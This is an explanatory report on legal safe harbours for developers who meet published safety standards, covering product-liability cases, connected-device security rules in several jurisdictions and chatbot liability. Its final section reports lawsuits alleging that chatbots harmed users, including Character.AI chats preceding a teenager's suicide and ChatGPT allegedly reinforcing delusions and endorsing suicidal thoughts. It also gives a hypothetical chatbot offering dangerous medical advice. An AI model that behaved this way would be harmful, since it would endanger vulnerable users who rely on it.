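# Safe harbours for developers who adopt published AI safety standards

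## What a safe harbour protects against

A safe harbour is a rule that gives defined legal protection to a party that meets stated conditions. The main condition is usually that a company follows a published standard and either declares its compliance or has an outside body certify it. Legislators have written such rules for connected devices, and some now propose them for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The value of the protection depends on what would happen to the company without it.

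### A product that passed the test

On 8 December 1969 Lee Ann Gryc, aged four, reached across an electric stove to switch off a timer. Her pyjama top touched a lit burner and caught fire at once, and the burns left permanent scars. The fabric was untreated cotton flannelette from the Riegel Textile Corporation, and it met the federal flammability standard for clothing. In the standard's test, a technician mounts a dried strip of cloth, two inches by six, at 45 degrees and holds a small flame to it for one second. A brushed fabric passes if it does not ignite in that second or if it takes more than four seconds to burn five inches. Riegel's flannelette did not ignite in one second, and when the testers forced it to ignite, it burned for 9.8 seconds on average.

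The jury still found Riegel liable. It awarded $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for flagrant misconduct. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both sums. The judges held that compliance with the test might be relevant to punitive damages but did not rule them out. They cited four earlier cases in which courts had refused to let compliance with the same test block ordinary compensation.

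The test was so weak that newspaper passed it with a 48 per cent margin of safety. An expert for the family dressed a child-sized mannequin in a copy of the pyjamas and set them alight. The flames ran from hem to neck in four to five seconds, and a pair made of newsprint burned only slightly faster. The textile industry had devised the test. Riegel's head of research knew that paper passed it, and in 1956 a senior Riegel official had written that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg".

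Gryc is an extreme case, because few companies can know as well as Riegel did that the standard they meet is worthless. Still, if a safe harbour had protected any maker whose cloth passed the test, Riegel could have owed the child nothing.

### Penalties and damages

A company that sells a dangerous product can lose money in two separate ways. One is a penalty from a regulator. For example, the clothing company The Limited and its subsidiary Mast Industries agreed to pay $500,000 to settle allegations by the CPSC, the US consumer product safety regulator. The CPSC alleged that they had knowingly imported and sold children's polyester pyjamas and bathrobes that failed the federal flammability standard. This kind of civil penalty goes to the government and punishes the breach of the standard, whether or not a garment burns a child.

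The other is damages, the money a company owes to people it has injured. Riegel's fabric was legal to sell, so the company faced no penalty under the flammability standard, but it still owed one family $1.75 million. A safe harbour against penalties would not have helped it.

US law on car safety explicitly treats state regulation and lawsuits separately. The section of the United States Code titled *Relationship to other laws* bars states from setting their own differing standards for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard already covers. The same section provides that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law under which most injured people sue. A carmaker that meets the federal standards can therefore still be held liable if a jury finds its car unsafe.

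Many safe harbours for connected devices reduce only the regulator's penalties, while most proposals for AI would protect developers against damages. That is a much larger request, because waiving damages leaves the loss with an injured person who had no say in the standard, whereas waiving a penalty means the government forgoes some revenue and deterrence.

### The basic legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a bicycle shop forgets to tighten a brake cable and the rider crashes as a result, the rider can recover damages by proving the shop was careless.

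Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A buyer who is scalded when her kettle's handle snaps must show that the kettle was defective and that the defect hurt her, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The two are harder to tell apart when the complaint concerns a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design rather than an error in making one unit. Many US courts then apply a "risk-utility" test: the design is defective if a reasonable person would conclude that the probability and seriousness of the harm outweigh the cost of preventing it. A saw sold without a two-dollar guard would probably be defective under this test. Formally, the court is judging the saw, but this is much like judging the conduct of the people who left the guard off.

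An affirmative defence defeats all or part of a claim if the defendant proves the facts that the defence requires. If a statute makes certification a complete defence, a ladder maker sued over a fall wins by proving that the ladder had a valid certificate on the day of the fall, even if the ladder was badly designed.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw unless the other side brings enough evidence against it. If the ladder maker had the same certificate, the court would start by presuming that it took reasonable care. The injured painter could still win by producing, say, emails in which engineers discussed cracking rungs.

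Self-certification is a company's formal declaration that it meets a standard, made without outside approval beforehand. American carmakers certify their cars this way. In 1971, a manufacturer of wrecker bodies wrote to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, about the government's "approval" of its lamp positions. NHTSA replied that it does not approve vehicles and that conformance is the manufacturer's responsibility. The agency checks compliance afterwards through random tests, which *OVSC Mission* describes.

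In third-party certification, a body independent of the company states that a standard is met. For instance, a toy maker might send a doll to an outside laboratory and sell it only once the laboratory has certified it.

A Californian bill on AI, SB 813, combined most of these terms. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. (That version called them "multistakeholder regulatory organisations"; later drafts call them independent verification organisations, or IVOs.) Certification at the time of the injury would be an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices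 serious safety problems, and puts the cars on public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the defence as drafted would prevent the family from recovering damages from either the company or the software's developer.

The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. In the committee's example, the family could now sue the fleet company, because the presumption covered only developers. The family could also sue the developer if they had evidence that it had been careless despite the certificate.

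### What compliance is worth without a safe harbour

Under US law, compliance with a standard is ordinarily evidence of care, but a court can still find that the defendant was careless. New Mexico's model jury instruction, which NMOneSource publishes as *Ordinary care; evidence*, states that compliance with industry or government standards is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, gives the same rule for the US as a whole.

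Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American case law, a company that breaks a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the type of victim who was harmed. But a company that obeys the statute can still be found negligent, because courts treat the legal standard as a minimum. A safe harbour changes this by making compliance with the standard enough, or presumptively enough, to show reasonable care.

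Compliance can count for even less where liability is strict. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a mobile scaffold whose platform had collapsed under a worker. The manufacturer's expert was ready to testify that the design met both federal workplace rules and the industry's own standard, but the trial judge excluded this evidence. The jury awarded $2.5 million, and the Supreme Court let the award stand. The lead opinion, which three of the six justices joined, reasoned that a seller is strictly liable even after taking "all possible care". On this view, compliance shows only how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body thought, while the jury must decide whether the product itself was defective.

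Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, puts Pennsylvania in a decided minority, though she also thinks courts on both sides have explained themselves poorly. On her reading, courts that admit the evidence usually do so because they treat the regulator as a kind of expert witness on whether the product is too dangerous. That only works if the jury can judge how good the expert is. The Gryc jury could, because the trial examined in depth how the flammability test worked and who had devised it, but a jury that learns only that a product is "certified" cannot.

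The one existing route to full protection is federal pre-emption. A state claim fails if Congress has displaced state law on the subject or if the claim conflicts with federal law. Chambers notes that defendants typically raise this argument in cases about prescription drugs and motor vehicles. Riegel also raised it and lost.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters point out that, under the ordinary rule, a firm that spends heavily on meeting a voluntary standard gets an argument that one jury may reject and another may accept a year later. Some firms respond by holding back useful products. One industry association told the US government that insurers had owned software for assessing crash photographs for years but had been afraid to use it, because they might be liable if someone contested a decision. With a safe harbour, a firm knows in advance what legal protection it will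 get for meeting the standard. Companies also have a reason to adopt a standard before any law compels them to, which matters when a technology changes faster than legislators can write rules. The US Chamber of Commerce made the incentive argument in the scaffold case, where it urged that compliance should be a defence to product liability claims. The academics and civil society experts who backed SB 813 relied more on speed, arguing that independent experts could keep the standards current while still answering to government.

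Opponents object that if a certified product hurts someone and the safe harbour bars the claim, the victim bears the loss. They also expect companies to take no precautions beyond the standard, since these would cost money without saving any in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that the original SB 813 would even give businesses using a certified system a reason not to look for dangers in it, because knowing about a danger was the only thing that might turn an accident into intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for clients would also have a motive to lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that a good standard needs no safe harbour, because a company can already tell the court that it complied, and that a safe harbour therefore makes a difference mainly when the standard is bad.

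That last argument is strong but goes a little too far, because certainty is valuable even when the standard is excellent. Under the ordinary rule, a company must go through a trial to find out how much its compliance counts, and in Pennsylvania it may not be able to mention that compliance. But a standard provides certainty only if people can apply it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses SB 813 was meant to attract, opposed the bill in part because the meanings of "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear.

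Until recently the idea got little attention in AI policy. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected public comments for its March 2024 report on AI accountability, but only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbours, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). Some doubted that AI companies should have them for harm their systems cause. Senator Dick Durbin opposed exempting developers from liability, and the advocacy group Global Partners Digital thought waivers inappropriate. Another commenter, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape responsibility. NTIA took no side and asked for a thorough examination of the options, with input from the people affected as well as the companies that would benefit.

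The term "safe harbour" also refers to two different kinds of protection, copyright rules that shield online platforms from claims over what their users upload and proposals to protect outside researchers who test AI systems for flaws.

### What the drafter has to choose

Anyone writing a safe harbour for damages or penalties must make five decisions, best made in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, a standard may be good enough to spare a company punitive damages but not nearly good enough to extinguish a claim.

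1. Which liability does the rule reduce? It may cover regulatory penalties, damages or both, and within damages it may cover negligence, strict liability or both. The amended SB 813 presumed "due care", which answers a negligence claim. Against a strict liability claim of the Pennsylvania kind it would do little, since care is not in issue there.

2. What legal form does the protection take? An affirmative defence and a rebuttable presumption are the main candidates. A weaker rule could simply guarantee that the jury hears about the compliance.

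3. How much liability does it remove? A rule that barred only punitive damages would have saved Riegel $1 million and left Lee Ann Gryc her $750,000.

4. Which standard must the company meet? The flammability test had an exact pass mark and measured the wrong thing. "Heightened care" is closer to what the public wants from an AI developer, but it has no pass mark at all.

5. Who certifies that the company meets it? The company may do so itself, as carmakers do, or an outside body may, and then someone has to vouch for the outside body. Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, applicants for the certifying role would have audited their own independence from the AI industry. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, counted itself among the handful likely to qualify.

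## How connected-device safe harbours work

California, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the US federal government have already made these five decisions for household devices that connect to the internet. Each made them differently, and the differences are easiest to see by following one product through all four systems.

A hypothetical home security camera joins the household Wi-Fi, films the living room and sends the video through the maker's servers to an app on the owner's phone. Each camera ships with its own random password, but a software bug lets anyone who enters a particular web address watch the video without one. A burglar finds the bug, watches the family leave with suitcases and breaks in. He runs into the grandmother, who had stayed at home, and knocks her down the stairs.

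Different officials police each set of rules, and the cost of a breach varies widely:

| Rules | Status | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Civil Code 1798.91.04 | In force since January 2020 | State attorney general and local public lawyers | None in the law itself; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| UK, Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | In force since April 2024 | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
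| EU, radio-equipment rules on cybersecurity | In force since August 2025 | National market surveillance authorities | Each member state sets its own |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US, Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary; not yet on any product | Federal Communications Commission and private label administrators | Loss of the label, plus federal penalties with no fixed sum |

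### California: two routes to "reasonable" security

Californian law requires the maker of a connected device to give it "a reasonable security feature or features". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the features must suit the device's function and the information it handles, and must be designed to protect the device and its information from unauthorised access. A laboratory cannot test whether a feature is reasonable, so the law offers two simpler ways to comply.

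The 2018 safe harbour applies to devices that people can log in to from outside the home network. The login counts as a reasonable security feature if each unit has a unique factory password or the user must create a new login before first use. A camera with a unique password printed on its sticker qualifies without its maker filing a declaration or an outsider examining the product.

It is unclear how much this settles, because the password rule begins "Subject to all of the requirements of subdivision (a)", which sets out the general duty. On a generous reading, the password on the sticker satisfies that duty and the bug is legally irrelevant. On a strict reading, the password counts only if the camera's security is appropriate in every other respect, so the rule hardly helps the maker.

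The legislature added the other route in 2022, through a bill called AB 2392. As enacted, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2392* (2022) lets a maker "elect to satisfy" the general duty by meeting three conditions together:

- The camera meets the baseline criteria of a labelling scheme that conforms to recommendations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards body.
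- It passes a conformity assessment that includes a test, inspection or certification by a third party.
- It carries the scheme's label, which is binary: a product either has it or does not, with no grades in between.

NIST published ten criteria in February 2022. The most relevant one for the camera is that only authorised people, services and components may reach its interfaces. The bug breaks this rule, and a competent tester would have a fair chance of finding it. Other criteria cover protecting stored and transmitted data, updating software securely, detecting security incidents and receiving reports from the public. This route therefore requires much more than the password rule.

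NIST's criteria may also cover more than the duty they satisfy. California defines a connected device as a physical object, whereas the criteria also cover the app and the remote servers that make the product work. If a bug were on the maker's server, it is doubtful that the general duty would apply. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392* (2022), an analysis written while the bill was pending, noted the mismatch, but the enacted text did not resolve it.

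The consumer organisation Consumer Reports made the main objection in *CR opposes, unless it is amended, CA 2392*, arguing that neither route amounts to reasonable security. Attackers can guess a password or trick the owner into revealing it, and a maker can issue unique passwords while leaving the rest of the device open, as the maker of the imaginary camera did. Consumer Reports accepted that the NIST route was stronger because it required an outside assessment, and wanted a version of it to replace the password rule. It also feared that a law tied to a paper of 4 February 2022 would soon be out of date, and thought companies could already defend themselves by showing they had followed a published standard.

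The bill's author and sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, had also written one of the 2018 bills. She replied that the drafters had deliberately worded the password rule to clarify the general duty, not to create a safe harbour. The committee's staff thought the law "arguably unclear" and called this strict reading "somewhat recursive", since a maker would satisfy the general duty by satisfying that same duty and also having a good password.

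Irwin's better argument for the new route was that shoppers cannot judge a camera's security for themselves, so they need a label backed by an independent tester, and makers need a reason to pay for the test. She described the bill in her statement as "an additional pathway to avoid potential litigation".

The final text adopts one of Consumer Reports' points by covering "any revisions or successor publications" of the NIST paper, so the standard can change without a new statute. But it also keeps the password rule, so a maker can still choose that cheaper option.

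The appliance manufacturers' trade association asked for manufacturers to be allowed to certify their own products. The committee's staff suggested that meeting NIST's criteria might be enough, with the assessment and label serving as a defence. The legislature kept the criteria, assessment and label as conditions, but made the route optional. No conforming labelling scheme existed in the United States in April 2022, so manufacturers could not have complied with the law if the route had been compulsory.

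### United Kingdom: three requirements and a signed statement

British law imposes no general duty of reasonable security on the camera's maker. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, ministers specify particular requirements, and so far they have specified three:

- Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user. A factory password must also be hard to guess, so a maker cannot number its cameras 0001, 0002 and so on.
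- The maker must publish a contact point for reporting security problems and explain when a person who reports one can expect an acknowledgement and updates.
- The maker must publish the minimum period during which it will supply security updates, including the date on which that period ends.

The regulations also contain a deeming rule, which treats a maker as having met a requirement if it meets a listed part of a published standard. The main standard is EN 303 645, a set of security rules for consumer devices from the European standards body ETSI. Its thirteen groups of provisions cover topics from passwords to the deletion of personal data, but the British rule uses only a few provisions, all from the first three groups. To meet the duty to receive vulnerability reports, a maker can instead follow listed clauses of ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard on how companies should handle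 such reports.

These provisions require nearly the same things as the regulations, so the deeming rule hardly weakens the requirements. Its value is mostly administrative, because a company that has already tested its camera against EN 303 645 for another country can reuse the results in Britain. Singapore's labelling scheme, for example, draws on that standard.

The maker declares its own compliance, and no outside body examines the camera before sale. A statement of compliance, signed by a named person, must accompany the camera. In it, the maker identifies the camera, gives the update period, and declares that, in its opinion, it has met the requirements or the deeming conditions. Importers and retailers may not supply the camera without the statement.

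The imaginary camera meets all three requirements despite its bug. Its passwords are random, and we can suppose that the maker's website gives a contact address and an end date for updates. Even if the maker learned about the bug, these regulations would not require it to fix the bug, because the rule on updates requires only that the maker announce how long it will provide them, and sets no minimum period.

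If the maker had shipped every camera with the password "admin", the Office for Product Safety and Standards could order it to comply, stop selling the cameras or recall them. The office could also impose the penalty in the table, plus up to £20,000 a day while the breach continued.

### European Union: the presumption of conformity

The EU separates legal requirements from technical detail. Legislators write "essential requirements" in general terms, such as protecting personal data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks standards bodies to turn them into technical standards. If the Commission finds a standard adequate, it lists the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This listing creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

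The presumption has two limits. It is rebuttable, so an authority can test the camera and show that it falls short. It also depends on the product actually meeting the standard. The European Union's *Article 27 Presumption of conformity* (2024), which sets out the new cybersecurity law's version, applies the presumption to products "in conformity with harmonised standards". A maker that signs a declaration in good faith but overlooks a failure gets no benefit from the signature. Under the original version of California's AI bill SB 813, by contrast, the certificate itself would have triggered the defence.

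#### The radio-equipment rules

A Wi-Fi camera is radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to avoid harming networks and, if it handles personal data, protect that data and the user's privacy. Equipment that transfers money must also protect against fraud. The first two requirements apply to the camera because it goes online and films people.

The matching standard, EN 18031, has one part for each requirement and relies largely on decision trees. For instance, the tester asks whether a given interface needs access control and, if so, whether the control is adequate. Each branch ends in a pass, a fail or "not applicable", which makes compliance far easier to check than it would be under an instruction to protect privacy.

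The Commission listed EN 18031 in January 2025 but with restrictions, mainly because parts of the standard allow a user to set no password, which the Commission did not accept as adequately secure. It therefore withheld the presumption from any product that lets its user go without one. It also found that the part on privacy did not guarantee parents control over toys and childcare devices, and that the part on fraud listed methods of securing updates that were not sufficient on their own for equipment handling money. The standard's explanatory passages confer no presumption either.

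These restrictions affect who must assess the camera. A maker may assess its own camera if it fully applies a standard that the Commission has listed for the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. If the camera's set-up screen had a button marked "skip password", its maker would lose both the presumption and the right to self-assess. The imaginary camera has no such button, so its maker can test it in-house, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

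If a bug makes a camera stream video to strangers, the camera does not meet EN 18031's access control requirements, so the presumption of conformity does not apply to it, even if the maker has declared that it complies. The national authority could then require the maker to fix the camera or take it off the market.

Riegel's pyjamas illustrate why it is useful to be able to list a standard with exceptions. A legislator who adopts an entire industry standard also adopts its weakest clause. The Commission instead listed EN 18031 but withheld the legal benefit where the standard was too lenient.

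#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) extends cybersecurity duties to almost all hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them from unauthorised access, give them secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities after sale. They must normally supply security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

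According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, most of the Act's obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Once the camera's maker learns that burglars are exploiting the bug, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. This duty also covers cameras sold before the Act's main obligations begin.

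Makers of most ordinary products, such as photo-editing programs or hard drives, may assess conformity themselves. The Act then names several groups of products that need more scrutiny:

- "Important" products of class I include smart locks, baby monitors, alarm systems and home security cameras. Their makers may self-assess only if they fully apply listed standards, or certain official equivalents, that cover the requirements.
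- "Important" products of class II, such as firewalls, always need an outside assessment. There is an exception in both classes for free and open-source software whose makers publish the technical documentation.
- "Critical" products include smartcards and gateways for smart meters. The Commission can require these to obtain a European cybersecurity certificate, and until it does they follow the rules for class II.

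Our camera is in class I, so its maker depends on the standards bodies to finish their work. As of 30 July 2026, the Commission had not yet listed a standard under the Act for any type of product, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). It was also preparing to postpone two of the deadlines for writing the standards by two months, to 31 October and 31 December 2026. If no suitable standard is listed when the main duties begin, the maker will have to pay a notified body even if its camera is excellent.

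For such a company, the right to avoid an outside assessment may be worth more than the presumption, which helps only if an authority questions the product. Avoiding the assessment saves money on every new model.

The Act protects a careful maker from the accusation that it broke the rules, but the national authority can still act against a compliant product, such as a camera. If the product creates a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, people's health or safety, the authority can order the maker to remove the risk or withdraw the product.

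### United States: a label without a safe harbour

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, owns the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. A recognised laboratory tests a device, and a private label administrator decides whether it qualifies. Shoppers can scan the code on the box to learn how long the maker will support the device and how to set it up safely.

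No camera carries the mark yet. The Biden administration announced the programme in July 2023, and the FCC adopted its framework in March 2024. The first lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 while the FCC was reviewing the company's alleged ties to China. In April 2026 the FCC announced that the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body, would replace it (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026).

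In October the FCC opened a further consultation. The law firm Wiley's client alert, *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, reported that the security controls and the methods for testing them were still undecided and that the FCC commissioner in charge was aiming for labels on products in 2027. Comments are due by 23 December 2026, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). One question is whether home security cameras should face more frequent checks after they go on sale.

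This delay also affects California. The federal label is an obvious candidate for the NIST-based scheme that AB 2392 requires, since both build on NIST's work on consumer devices, but a camera maker hoping to use the label for the Californian route still has to wait.

#### What industry asked for

When the FCC proposed the label, it asked whether a company that had the label and maintained its device's security should have a defence against damages after a cyberattack. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly agreed that it should in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2023). The Chamber wanted protection for the makers, sellers and users of labelled devices, and for the private bodies that administer or accredit labelling schemes. This protection could be a safe harbour against lawsuits or something more comprehensive. The Chamber also wanted Congress to override conflicting state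 laws and companies to be able to choose from a range of existing standards.

The Chamber's case was serious. Companies face attackers, often backed by foreign states, and the Chamber argued that the US government does little to protect them. If officials believe that a label shows good security, they should give it legal weight. There was also some evidence that liability discourages participation. In 2022, NIST had reported to the White House that companies feared buyers or courts might treat a label as a warranty. For such companies, joining a voluntary scheme creates a new risk, because the label is a public claim about the product that may turn out to be false.

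But the Chamber wanted to let a company choose its own standard and be protected from claims by people its product harmed. Its retailers and certifiers would be protected too. In the grandmother's case, perhaps nobody in the chain of sale would owe her anything.

#### What the FCC decided

In its March 2024 order, the FCC declined to override state law or create a safe harbour. It said only that the label was an "indicium of reasonableness", meaning a sign that the company took reasonable care. It accepted that a fuller safe harbour might persuade more companies to take part, but doubted that it could sensibly pronounce on liability under laws outside its remit. It also shared the worry of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that shoppers might trust the label less if it protected companies from lawsuits.

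Consumer Reports had raised a different objection, that a safe harbour would change little because a company would still have to prove it had done everything a sound security programme requires. That is true of a safe harbour that depends on actual security, but much less true of the version the Chamber favoured, in which protection would depend on having the label.

The FCC's phrase leaves a maker's position under ordinary US law roughly unchanged. A regulator's opinion might influence a jury, but it does not bind a state court. The FCC also left each state to decide whether the label satisfies the state's own safe harbour for companies with good security practices.

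Once labels exist, the scheme will have penalties of its own. If the administrator finds the camera's bug and concludes that the camera no longer meets the programme's rules, the maker will have 20 days to report how it has fixed the problem, or it will lose the label. A company that uses the mark fraudulently could face FCC penalties, a trademark suit or a case for deceptive practices. The order gives no fixed sum, but it cites a case in which the FCC proposed a $1.2 million penalty against a company for marketing 33 unauthorised radio devices.

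### Narrow tests, and claims that survive them

All four regimes are meant to make security something a company can check, and those that have succeeded did so through narrow questions. For example, anyone can find out in minutes whether two cameras share a password. EN 18031 covers more than that, but it also divides security into separate decisions. NIST's criteria are broader and describe results without prescribing methods, so they can suit many devices, but someone still has to write the tests, which is part of the work the FCC has yet to finish.

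A device can pass narrow tests and still be insecure. The imaginary camera meets all three British requirements and, on the generous reading, California's general duty, even though strangers are watching the living room through it. If the law treated meeting those requirements as a complete defence, the grandmother would get nothing. Her claim survives under all four regimes, but for a different reason in each.

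In Britain, the deeming rule only treats the maker as having complied with "a security requirement" of the Act, so the grandmother can still sue for negligence. She can also sue under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. That law has a defence for defects that result from obeying a legal requirement, but no rule on passwords obliged the maker to leave its video open.

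The EU's presumption likewise covers only the essential requirements of the radio rules or the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, describe the EU's separate product liability law as complementary. Consumer organisations will, however, be able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act itself, and a maker whose product met a listed standard would start such a private case with the presumption in its favour.

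The federal label would give the device's maker only the FCC's opinion that the company had probably acted reasonably, and the grandmother could dispute that with evidence about the bug.

California's text is the most explicit and the most likely to influence a jury. Section 1798.91.06 gives public lawyers the exclusive power to enforce the security duty, so she cannot sue for a breach of it. Under the same section, the law does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so she keeps her ordinary claims for negligence and for a defective product. But the maker's lawyer could tell the jury that the legislature deems a unique password "a reasonable security feature". Her lawyer would have to explain that the legislature was describing protection against one kind of entry, and that the attacker got in another way.

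## When a learned system is defective or its developer careless

In the camera case, the grandmother's lawyer can point to a specific programming mistake that let anyone with the right web address see the video. A person harmed by an AI model usually has no such mistake to point to, which makes several ordinary legal tests harder to apply and affects what a safe harbour for AI developers would have to cover.

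### Written and learned behaviour

Conventional software, here called deterministic software, follows rules that programmers wrote, and an engineer can check those rules against a specification. A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from parameters, which are numbers a computer has fitted to data.

A hypothetical thermostat has a temperature sensor outside the house that sends each reading as a number from 0 to 255. The sensor's designers reserved the upper half of that range for temperatures below zero, so −3 °C is sent as 253. The programmer who wrote the thermostat's code forgot this convention. On the first freezing night, the thermostat interprets the outdoor temperature as 253 °C and turns off the heating, and an elderly tenant develops hypothermia.

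The specification requires the heating to work down to −30 °C. An engineer can read the code, find the line that breaks this requirement and correct it. She can then try all 256 possible readings in a few seconds and confirm that the bug is gone.

A hypothetical chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations about health. A man who takes blood thinners writes that he has fallen and has a headache. He should go to hospital at once, but the chatbot recommends taking ibuprofen and going to bed early. He has a bleed in his brain and never fully recovers.

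The developer trained the model by adjusting billions of parameters, a little at a time, until its output resembled the training text, and then adjusted them again to favour replies that human or automated raters preferred. No programmer wrote a rule about falls and blood thinners. Each reply depends on vast numbers of parameters together. Researchers can sometimes work out which parts of a model influence a behaviour, but they cannot read a model from start to finish as an engineer reads code.

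The important difference does not depend on randomness. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, but a developer can switch this off. If the hardware and settings also stay the same, the man will get the same bad advice every time he sends the same message. Engineers could then reproduce the failure, but they would still have no faulty line of code to correct. They also wouldn't know how the chatbot would have replied if he had written "bumped my head" instead of "fell".

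Developers therefore learn how a model behaves by testing samples of conversations, and they can easily miss rare failures. A tester who tries 10,000 medical conversations with this chatbot has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous reply. She needs about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Both figures hold only if her test conversations resemble real ones and she recognises dangerous advice.

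Conventional software has plenty of faults too. In *When “Things” Go Wrong*, an article on connected medical devices, Corbin notes that defect-free software does not exist. But when developers discover a fault in conventional software, they can usually trace it to something a person wrote. Many AI products contain both conventional and learned software. The age check on a chatbot app, for example, may be conventional code even though the replies come from a learned model.

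### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and US courts have long disagreed about whether software is one. The thermostat is clearly covered because it is a physical object, but a separate company that wrote its code might argue that it had supplied a service. National Law Review's *Product Liability in the Internet of Things*, written soon after California passed its law on connected devices, reported that most courts considered software a service.

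The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots that imitated television characters. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's account was true.

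Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or information as products. One court had refused to apply product liability to a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when an injured person claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and the chatbots' human mannerisms.

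This distinction makes the case harder for the man with the head injury. A piece of information harmed him, so his lawyer would have to challenge a design choice behind it, such as how the developer trained the model or the absence of a safeguard. An age check is plainly part of an app's design, but it is less clear whether a tendency that emerged from training counts as design or as part of the words the model produces.

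Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If higher courts decide that it is, most claims, including those for negligence, would probably fail, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, whose author favours that result. Developers would then have much less need for a safe harbour.

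No jury or appeal court reviewed the Garcia ruling. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms on 7 January 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. Chambers reads it as rejecting the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the product question as still open. Both readings are defensible, because Conway decided the question for Garcia's claims as pleaded, and no other court has to follow her.

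Two procedural rulings in 2026 did not settle when a learned system is defective or its developer careless. In February a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) concerns coordination and does not decide the merits. In April a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI, over a murder-suicide, continue alongside a related state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one.

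AI companies have argued in motions that product liability should not apply to chatbots. Google said in May that such liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). Florida's attorney general takes the opposite position and sued OpenAI in June for strict liability as well as negligence (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026).

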